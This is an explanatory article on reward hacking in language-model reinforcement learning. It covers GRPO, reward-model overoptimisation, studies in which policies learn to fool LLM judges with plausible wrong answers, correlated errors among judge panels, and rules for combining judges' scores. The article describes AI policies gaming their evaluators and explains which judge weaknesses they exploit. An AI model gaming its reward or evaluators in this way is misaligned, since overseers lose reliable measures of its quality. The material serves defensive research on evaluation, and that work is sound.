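# Judge mixtures and explicit constraints as defences against evaluator exploitation in language model training

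## How a language model learns to exploit its evaluator

A language model first learns to predict text and imitate worked examples. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to any prompt. The evaluator is whatever scores or accepts those responses. It stands in for the target quality, which is harder to measure, such as whether an answer is true or whether a reader would find it useful. A policy exploits its evaluator when it raises the score without a matching gain in the target quality. This is more commonly called reward hacking.

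Developers have two defences besides building a better evaluator. They can score each response with several judges, so that exploiting one judge's flaws is not enough to earn a high score. They can also place explicit constraints on the policy that forbid certain responses and limit its drift from the original model, regardless of score.

### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows the training loop in a simple form. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used it to train a reasoning model. At each step the policy wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. The evaluator gave every response a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turned the rewards for one question into advantages:

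$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, while a clipping rule limits the size of each change. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, the advantage measures only how a response compares with others for the same prompt.

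Suppose an evaluator gives 1 to two of eight responses and 0 to the other six. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one −0.58. The calculation doesn't take into account why the evaluator accepted a response, so if one of the two is correct and the other is wrong but plausible, both get the same advantage. Over many steps, the policy shifts towards whatever kind of response the evaluator accepts most reliably.

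### Reward models, judges and verifiers

A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers response $a$ to response $b$ is $\sigma(r(a)-r(b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The number therefore predicts preference, and raters can prefer an incorrect response. *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Meta, warns that reward models may give high values to wrong solutions to mathematics problems or to refusals of harmless questions.

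A judge gives a response a verdict or a score. It can be a rule-based script that counts paragraphs or looks for a keyword, or a language model instructed to assess the response. A judge makes a mistake when it passes a bad response (a false acceptance) or fails a good one (a false rejection).

A verifier is a judge that checks output against something known. DeepSeek-AI compared the policy's final answers with reference answers in mathematics and ran its code against test cases in programming. It did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them in large-scale training. General conversation has no reference answer, so the team used reward models there. It limited them to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement-learning stage because it found that more steps might lead to reward hacking.

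Verifiers have weaknesses too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, groups four mechanisms under "reward hacking": exploiting a learned reward, exploiting a test suite, tampering with the environment that runs the code, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against combining them into a single rate. Panels of judges mainly address the exploitation of learned rewards.

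### Two courses of exploitation

In the classic account, training a model to raise its evaluator's score improves its responses at first and later makes them worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against one of the small models, using the gold model's score as the true score. As the policy's score from the small model kept rising, its gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

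They plotted the gold score against KL divergence, a measure, in nats, of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy (the model as it stood before reinforcement learning). With $d$ for the square root of that divergence, the curve for reinforcement learning was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ captures the gain from optimisation and $\beta$ the loss from exploitation. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy travel further before the gold score turns down. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. More preference data also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how much.

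*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that, with a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons, the possible gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$, where $K$ is the KL divergence the trainers allow. Once the divergence exceeds about $\log M$, increasing it further adds no true reward and may reduce it. Collecting more data raises this threshold slowly, since a hundred times as many comparisons adds only about 4.6 nats. The formula closely fitted experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small models of 0.6 to 4 billion. However, those experiments selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy and did not use reinforcement learning.

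A policy can also learn to exploit its evaluator without first getting better at the task. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used self-play to train Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The same model wrote answers, judged them without seeing a reference answer, and learned to prefer those it had accepted. The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, but a hidden comparison with the reference answers showed that accuracy stayed near 0.20.

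Before training began, the policy got about four in five problems wrong and the judge accepted 65% of those wrong answers, so about seven in ten accepted answers were wrong. A judge without a reference answer can only assess whether a solution looks right, and self-play made wrong solutions look better. When Zhou rewarded exact matches with the reference answer and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

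Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the policy answer without writing out its reasoning. With normal reasoning, the gap between pass rate and accuracy shrank from 0.74 to around 0.1, as expected, because a policy that is mostly right gives few wrong answers that could pass. The low-accuracy case is still harder for a developer to handle. Stopping early works on a curve like the one Gao and colleagues drew, which has a peak to stop at, but it does little when accuracy never rises.

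### A single judge without a reference answer

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran the same kind of test with GRPO and separate judges, which makes the study a useful baseline for any defence. Wang first trained the policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. GRPO training then ran for 150 to 250 steps, each using eight problems with eight responses per problem. The judge was a language model with frozen weights. It saw the problem and the proposed solution but no reference answer, and was prompted to judge whether the final answer was correct. The reward was a rescaled difference between the judge's scores for "Yes" and "No". The objective had no KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

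Wang measured each judge's quality before training by its AUC. This is the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A response counted as accepted if its score cleared a threshold that let through 80% of correct answers at the start. The table gives the results for the 0.5B policy on 200 held-out problems, with the judges in order of AUC.

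| Judge | AUC before training | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.09 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.33 → 0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.11 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.33 → 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.33 → 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.33 → 0.25 |
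| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| None (reward for correct answers) | – | – | 0.33 → 0.32 |

By the end of training, the Qwen2.5-1.5B judge accepted every answer the policy gave, though fewer than one in ten were correct. The policy exploited the 7B judge from the same family much less, with acceptance rising by 0.11 and accuracy staying flat. The larger policy showed a milder version of the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.43 under the 1.5B judge and did not change under the 7B judge, while acceptance rose under both.

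The accepted wrong answers contained no strange strings or tricks. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the result with a score of 0.82. Of 220 accepted answers that Wang classified, 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained arithmetic errors.

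Flat accuracy could also mean that the recipe was too short or too weak to teach anything, so Wang repeated it with a reward for correct answers in place of the judge. The 1.5B policy gained 0.054 in accuracy on 500 held-out problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so its flat results can be attributed to the judge. The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero, so its failure to improve under the judges is weak evidence against them. Its collapses are stronger evidence, because with the same recipe it finished at 0.32 under the correct-answer reward but at 0.09 and 0.02 under the two judges with the lowest AUC.

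A team that watched only the training run could have missed all this, because accuracy on the sampled training responses rose early in 11 of the 12 pairings of judge and policy. For the 0.5B policy under the 3B judge, the accuracy of random samples on held-out problems had risen by 0.13 at step 50, while the accuracy of greedy answers (produced by always picking the most probable next token) had changed by only 0.004. The policy was giving its usual answer more often, but that answer was no better than before. The correct-answer reward produced the same early rise, so the rise is not a sign of exploitation either.

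Judges with a higher AUC tended to be exploited less deeply. Wang measures depth as the rise in a judge's false acceptance rate during training, divided by the largest rise possible, so a depth of 1 means that the judge now accepts every wrong answer. Over the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between depth and AUC was −0.69 (interval −0.94 to −0.14). Size is a poorer guide to depth across model families. With the 0.5B policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached depths of 0.37 (Qwen), 0.67 (Llama) and 0.85 (OLMo). Even a good judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 16% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training.

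The true uncertainty is wider than the intervals because there are only twelve pairings, and they share judges and policies. Wang could not determine whether the judge's own quality or its lead over the policy sets the speed of exploitation, which is the question in the paper's title. The study covers one task and one prompt, with two to four runs per pairing, and its judges answered in a single token without reasoning first. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the code, computed the statistics and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the figures. Zhou's experiments, which used other models and another training method, do support the central pattern. It is unknown how far the exact depths carry over to large policies and reasoning judges.

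### Adding judges and adding constraints

A panel, in which several judges score the same response, can let through fewer wrong answers than a single judge. Before training, the Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B judges in Wang's study each accepted about 45% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers. If their mistakes were independent, requiring both to accept would let through about 20% of wrong answers, but it would also reduce the share of correct answers accepted from 80% to 64%. Independence is an optimistic assumption because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Zhou found that errors that arose against one judge also fooled judges from other model families.

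Constraints work on the policy's side of the problem. In an ordinary weighted sum of scores, a response can make up for a violation by scoring well elsewhere. A constraint removes that trade. Xu and colleagues write the training problem as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(s,a)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr[(s,a)\in\Sigma] = 1, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

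where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ the response, $r$ the reward model's score and $\Sigma$ the set of prompt–response pairs that satisfy every requirement. In one of their algorithms the condition on $\Sigma$ becomes a gate: a response that fails any check gets a reward of zero, however highly the reward model rated it. The condition on KL divergence caps the policy's drift from the reference policy. A cap of this sort leaves the evaluator's faults in place, and Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty in their experiments acted much like stopping early.

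### Three meanings of "mixture"

Papers on both defences use "mixture" or "ensemble" of judges for arrangements that protect against different things. In a panel, several judges assess the same quality of the same response. A response then has to fool more than one judge, which gives protection only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Developers also use "mixture" to mean that each task has its own evaluator. DeepSeek-AI sent mathematics and code to rule-based checks, and split general queries into a helpfulness set and a safety set, each with its own reward model. This matches each prompt to the most suitable evaluator but adds no redundancy, because if a policy exploits a fault in the helpfulness model, no other evaluator checks helpfulness.

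Judges can also veto responses, each for one kind of failure, while a separate reward model ranks the responses that pass. Xu and colleagues' "mixture of judges" does this and uses different judges for different kinds of prompt. For general conversation, one judge checks for false refusals and another checks factual accuracy. For mathematics prompts, a judge checks the answer. If the factuality judge misses a false statement, no other judge is checking for it. The results are therefore evidence about vetoes and specialised judges, but provide little evidence about whether several judges of the same quality are harder to fool than one.

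## Choosing judges whose mistakes differ

A second judge adds more protection the less its mistakes overlap with the first judge's. The usual measure of this overlap is φ, the ordinary correlation between the two judges' errors across the same items, with each verdict scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. φ is 0 when one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's, and 1 when both judges fail on exactly the same items.

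If each judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $p$, and φ is the correlation of their mistakes on wrong answers, the chance that both accept it is $p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.45$, as for the pair of judges from Wang's study, that chance is 20% at φ = 0 and 30% at φ = 0.39. At φ = 1 it is 45%, so the second judge adds nothing. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average φ of 0.391 among nine well-known models, so the middle value is realistic.

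### The effective number of judges

A panel helps because its members' separate mistakes partly cancel when their scores are averaged. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how far this goes. Suppose $k$ judges score responses on a common scale, each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\rho$. The variance of the panel's mean error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

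$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right)$$

As the panel grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. Adding more judges with the same correlation will not remove the second term.

A panel of $m$ independent judges would have a mean error with variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two variances equal and solving for $m$ gives the effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as the correlated panel:

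$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish used it for samples of people who tend to answer alike. For verdicts that are either right or wrong, Kohli replaces $\rho$ with the average φ. Nine judges with an average φ of 0.391 are then equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. The table shows how this number changes with panel size and correlation.

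| Judges in the panel | Effective number at φ = 0.391 | Effective number at φ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 1.95 | 2.78 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.46 |
| No limit | 2.56 | 5.00 |

Three judges at the lower correlation have almost as high an effective number as nine at the higher one. The ceiling in the last row is 1/φ, so only a lower correlation can raise it. The effective number measures redundancy, not accuracy, so judges that answered at random would count as fully independent even though their verdicts would be useless.

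### Nine judges worth about two

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. They labelled 1,000 items from each of three parts of ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled every item. In the MNLI and SNLI parts, the judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two accounts of what happened between two observations. Kohli treated the 100 people's majority label as correct. The judges also labelled 1,000 items from RewardBench, which is the closest of the four sets to a judge's work in training because the judge picks the better of two responses to a prompt.

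| Test | Average φ | Effective number | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel's majority vote beat the best single judge by 0.2 points on MNLI, which is within noise, and did worse than the best judge on the other three tests. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely changed the results. Panels still have some value when a developer lacks the labelled answers needed to identify the best judge. On MNLI the nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, so the panel beat a randomly picked judge by about 4.5 points on average.

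The last column comes from a simulation in which each judge kept its own error rates but voted independently of the others. Kohli estimated those rates separately for easy, medium and hard items, measuring difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed. This accounts for the possibility that judges fail together simply because some items are hard for everyone. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap on MNLI. With ten levels of difficulty instead of three, it explained between 13% and 34%, depending on the dataset. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average φ on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

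The labels are a more serious worry. Where annotators disagree, the majority label is debatable, and judges that all prefer the minority view are marked wrong together. Afrin and Shihab prove a version of this for numerical scores, where random error in the reference adds its whole variance to the judges' apparent shared error. Disputed labels probably explain some of the correlation Kohli found, but they can't explain most of it. All nine judges failed on 51 MNLI items, and 36 of those were in the third of the dataset where annotators disagreed most. But on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67, and RewardBench, whose labels don't depend on a vote, gave the lowest figure of the four tests.

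A larger panel of newer models did no better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 models from ten providers, including Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6, on the same three ChaosNLI tasks. The effective numbers of independent judges were 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00. Under the formula, these imply average correlations between 0.43 and 0.49, higher than among Kohli's nine. The majority vote beat the best single judge only on SNLI.

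Li and colleagues also compared the judges with the full spread of human labels on each item, and the panels looked bigger on those measures. The panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item when measured by the error in its distribution of votes, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the variety of its members' deviations. Those figures matter for a panel meant to reproduce the range of human opinion, but the count of about two is the relevant one for a judge that accepts or rejects responses.

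### An earlier result in favour of panels

The case for panels looked stronger in 2024. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) compared a panel of three small models (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. It measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel cost less than a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

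Kohli reconciles the two studies by describing this as a comparison with the average judge. But Verga and colleagues report every member's score, and the panel beat its best member on three of four tests. Three of the tests measured κ, and the differences there were small. The panel won on Natural Questions (0.763 against 0.749) and TriviaQA (0.906 against 0.902) and lost on HotpotQA (0.867 against 0.873). The fourth test ranked chatbots, and the panel's ranking correlated with the public leaderboard at 0.917, against 0.883 for the best members.

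The tasks may explain more of the difference. In the three question-answering tests, the judges saw a reference answer and only had to decide whether the response contained it. Mistakes in this matching could well be more random than mistakes about what a sentence implies, and voting removes random mistakes. GPT-4 also did poorly partly because of the prompt's wording, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its κ on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

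On one dataset, each judge scored its own model's answers most generously, and pooling judges from three model families also diluted this bias. That matters to a developer whose policy and judge come from the same family, even if the panel is no more accurate overall.

### Why accurate models fail together

Language models make correlated errors outside judging too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, when both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, which had more options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

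They then used regression to look for what the similar pairs had in common. In the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the rate of agreement and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that accounts for the probabilities models give to each option.

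Choosing the most accurate judges for a panel tends to mean choosing judges that make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions.

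Kim and colleagues also had single models mark the other models' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It often overrated models from its own provider the most. The policy being trained may also share a judge's mistakes, so a developer should compare each judge's errors with the policy's as well as with the other judges'.

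### What selection does to the remaining error

The effective number describes error on typical responses. But training concentrates on the highest-scoring responses, a disproportionate number of which the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab analyse the simplest case, in which a model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest mean score from the panel.

They assume that the panel's mean error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. The selected response can't be overrated by more than the largest error among the $N$, so it is enough to limit that. Let $z_i$ be the mean error on response $i$. For any positive $\lambda$, $e^{\lambda \max z_i}$ is no larger than the sum of all the $e^{\lambda z_i}$, and the assumption about tails limits the expected value of each term to $e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$. Taking logarithms gives

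$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i z_i\right] \le \frac{\log N}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2\log N / v}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2v\log N}$. On average, the panel overrates the winning response by at most this amount, beyond any overrating common to all responses to that prompt. The expected loss in target quality, compared with the best available response, is at most twice this bound.

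In the table, each judge's error has a standard deviation of 1, and $v$ is the variance of the mean error, calculated with the variance formula. This choice of $v$ is exact for normal errors.

| Panel | $v$ | Bound for 32 responses | Bound for 1,024 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | 2.63 | 3.72 |
| Four judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.625 | 2.08 | 2.94 |
| Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.63 |
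| Four independent judges | 0.25 | 1.32 | 1.86 |

Four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 lower the bound for 32 responses by about a fifth, while four independent judges halve it. Searching over more responses can cancel the gain. For example, at a correlation of 0.5, a panel with an unlimited number of judges scoring 1,024 responses has the same bound as a single judge scoring 32.

These are upper limits, and the actual values can be far lower. Afrin and Shihab simulated normally distributed errors for 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of responses. The average overrating never exceeded 56% of its upper limit, and the loss in quality never exceeded 12% of its limit.

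The result also doesn't extend to reinforcement learning. It covers searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the limit on errors still holds given the search's history so far. A policy that changes in response to its judges can break that condition by moving towards responses on which they err more often. The mathematics therefore supports choosing judges whose errors are less correlated, but it doesn't predict how much exploitation a training run will produce.

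One part of the analysis does carry over. If a panel overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking of those responses doesn't change. GRPO also cancels this error, because it subtracts the group's mean reward. The harmful errors are those that favour some responses to a prompt over others.

### Agreement can hide a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores can't show when the panel is making a shared error. They write each score as the sum of the response's true quality, the judge's constant offset for the prompt, and an error. Suppose an amount $h$ varies from one response to another but averages zero. Adding $h$ to each response's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

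Suppose every judge on a panel gives response A 0.9 and response B 0.5. These scores may be correct, or every judge may be overrating A by 0.4 and underrating B by 0.4, in which case B is the better response. However many judges there are, the developer cannot tell which is true from the scores alone without a further assumption about how errors arise.

Disagreement among judges reveals only the part of their errors that they don't share. Under the same assumptions as the variance formula, and if the judges have equal offsets, the expected spread of scores around the panel mean is $\sigma^2\frac{k-1}{k}(1-\rho)$. As the correlation $\rho$ rises, this spread shrinks but the variance of the mean error grows, so judges can agree more closely even as their average becomes less reliable.

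In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. To estimate shared error, a developer needs an anchor, an outside source of truth such as a set of labelled answers.

### Different families, prompts and evidence

A developer with labelled answers can measure how much independence each way of varying the judges adds. The easiest way is to choose models from different families, but Kohli's results suggest that this alone gains little. Pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs all combined models from different families, and the highest φ was 0.603, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula, that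 pair is equivalent to 1.25 independent judges, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout, with a φ of 0.161, are equivalent to 1.72.

A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had an effective number of 1.93, compared with an average of 2.09 for any seven of the nine judges. The more diverse panel was slightly worse, probably because the best judges fail on the same hard items. Li and colleagues compared random nine-judge panels with panels that had at most one judge per provider. The limit raised their measure of variety by about 0.1 on two tasks, from about 4.5, and didn't change it on the third.

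Reward models show a similar overlap. Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and two from the same family to about 1.1. They used another reward model as the standard of quality, so its errors may have made the four look more alike than they are.

Choosing judges by their measured errors works better than choosing them by developer. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two. On all three ChaosNLI tasks and a test of toxic comments, at least one such change improved both accuracy and variety. For SNLI, they replaced the judges ranked first and fourth for accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, with those ranked 30th and 32nd, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. The five-judge panel's accuracy rose by 0.25 points and its measure of variety by 56%.

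Across all cases, variety rose by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. Li and colleagues chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains on fresh items would probably be smaller. Their measure of variety also differs from the effective number defined above, so a 56% rise in one doesn't mean a 56% rise in the other.

Measuring the overlap may take only a few hundred labelled items, since Kohli's estimate of the effective number settled after 200 to 300. It also helps to count the wrong responses that every judge accepts, because a policy in training benefits most from responses that fool the whole group. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of judges can't determine how often the whole group fails at once.

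Rewording the prompt seems to do almost nothing to make judges' mistakes differ. When Kohli gave all nine judges a rephrased prompt, the effective number on MNLI was 2.17, and when the labels appeared in reverse order it was 2.15. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Each test changed every judge's prompt in the same way, so the results show that the correlation doesn't depend on one wording, but not what happens when judges on the same panel have different prompts.

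Li and colleagues came closer to that by reordering the options for one judge at a time in panels of ten. The average change in their measure of variety was between −0.01 and +0.10. Larger changes to the prompts, such as asking each judge about a different kind of fault, might have a greater effect. Kohli leaves open whether worked examples or assigned personas would alter the correlation. A better prompt can still make a single judge more accurate, as it did for GPT-4.

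The strongest argument is for giving judges different evidence. Language models that judge whether the same solution looks right can all be fooled by the same persuasive mistake. In the problem about Randy's pictures, a script that compared the final answer with the reference would have rejected the wrong sum that the judge accepted, however convincing the working. For code, a verifier can run the program against tests, and a confident explanation in the comments doesn't affect whether they pass.

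These verifiers also have faults, such as a wrong reference answer or a test suite with gaps, but those faults have little to do with how persuasive a response sounds. In discussing anchors, Afrin and Shihab argue that an exact verifier paired with a separate judge is more credible than two closely related language models. Their argument is based on how the errors arise and doesn't give a value of φ for the formula.

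A rubric, which lists points for a judge to check, gives the judge information that the response doesn't contain if an expert writes it with the correct answer in mind. If the rubric only asks whether the reasoning is clear and complete, the judge still relies on the policy's own account, and a second judge with the same rubric is likely to be misled by the same responses.

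## Combining several scores into one reward

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward for each response, so a developer with several judges has to choose a rule for combining their scores. The rule determines how much a policy can increase its reward by exploiting one judge's errors.

### Putting scores on one scale

Raw scores from different judges aren't comparable. If one judge scores from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 10, their average mostly follows the judge with the wider scale. Afrin and Shihab therefore convert judge $j$'s raw score $s_j$ to

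$$r_j = \frac{s_j - \mu_j}{\tau_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ corrects for the judge's general leniency and $\tau_j$ for the width of its scale. Both numbers come from responses set aside for this purpose.

Matching the units doesn't guarantee that a one-point rise means the same gain in quality for every judge. Replacing scores with ranks doesn't guarantee it either, because ranks discard the size of the gaps between responses. When a judge's scores aren't evenly spaced, Afrin and Shihab recommend learning to convert them using a common target. One way is isotonic calibration, which fits a non-decreasing curve that maps the judge's scores to measured quality. If the curve is fitted on labelled mathematics answers, a calibrated score of 0.8 from any judge would mean that about 80% of answers with that score are correct.

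A further problem with reward models is that their scores can include an arbitrary constant that differs from prompt to prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that Bradley–Terry training depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt therefore leaves the training loss unchanged, so two equally good reward models can settle on different constants.

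Adding a constant to one judge's scores for a prompt doesn't change how the mean ranks the responses, because every response rises equally. It can change how the minimum ranks them. Suppose judge A gives two responses 0.9 and 0.5, and judge B gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The minimums are 0.2 and 0.5, so the second response wins. If judge B scores everything on this prompt 5 points higher, the minimums become 0.9 and 0.5, and the first response wins. Both minimums now come from judge A, so judge B no longer has any influence.

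Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls every reward model towards the same zero point. Reward models trained on absolute labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't need the correction. Another remedy is to take each judge's average score over a group of responses to the same prompt and subtract it from that judge's score for each response.

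### What each rule rewards

The simplest rule is the mean of the scores. Another is the minimum, which pays only what the strictest judge would give. A third option subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_j - \bar r)^2$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the $k$ scores, the sum divided by $k$ is their variance, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In a majority vote, each judge passes or fails the response, and the reward is 1 if most pass it.

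The table applies these rules to three responses. It uses $\lambda = 1$ and counts a score of at least 0.65 as a pass.

| Response | Three judges' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus variance | Votes to pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 3 |
| Fools one judge | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.733 | 0.600 | 0.698 | 1 |
| Fools all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 3 |

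Under the mean, the policy does better by fooling one judge than by answering honestly. It gains a third of whatever it adds to that judge's score, and if scores have no upper limit, a large enough gain from one judge can offset any loss from the others. The minimum removes this incentive, because only a rise in the lowest score raises the reward. A majority vote also rejects the response that fools one judge, but fooling two would be enough. A response that fools all three gets the same reward as the honest response under the vote, and a higher reward under the other rules.

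The variance penalty works here only if $\lambda$ is large enough. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the response that fools one judge scores 0.716 and beats the honest one. $\lambda$ has to exceed about 0.94 to reverse the order. If the same judges scored out of 10 instead of 1, a $\lambda$ of about 0.094 would be enough, because the variance grows with the square of the scale. Subtracting the standard deviation instead avoids this dependence on units.

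Using the minimum score can penalise a good response when one judge is too harsh. Suppose one of three judges wrongly gives an honest response 0.3 and the others still give it 0.7. The mean falls to 0.567 and the minimum to 0.3, but two judges still pass the response in a vote. The minimum is also noisier. For five judges with independent, normally distributed errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the error variance is $0.20\sigma^2$ for the mean and about $0.45\sigma^2$ for the minimum. A policy trained on the minimum may learn to avoid features that only one judge penalises.

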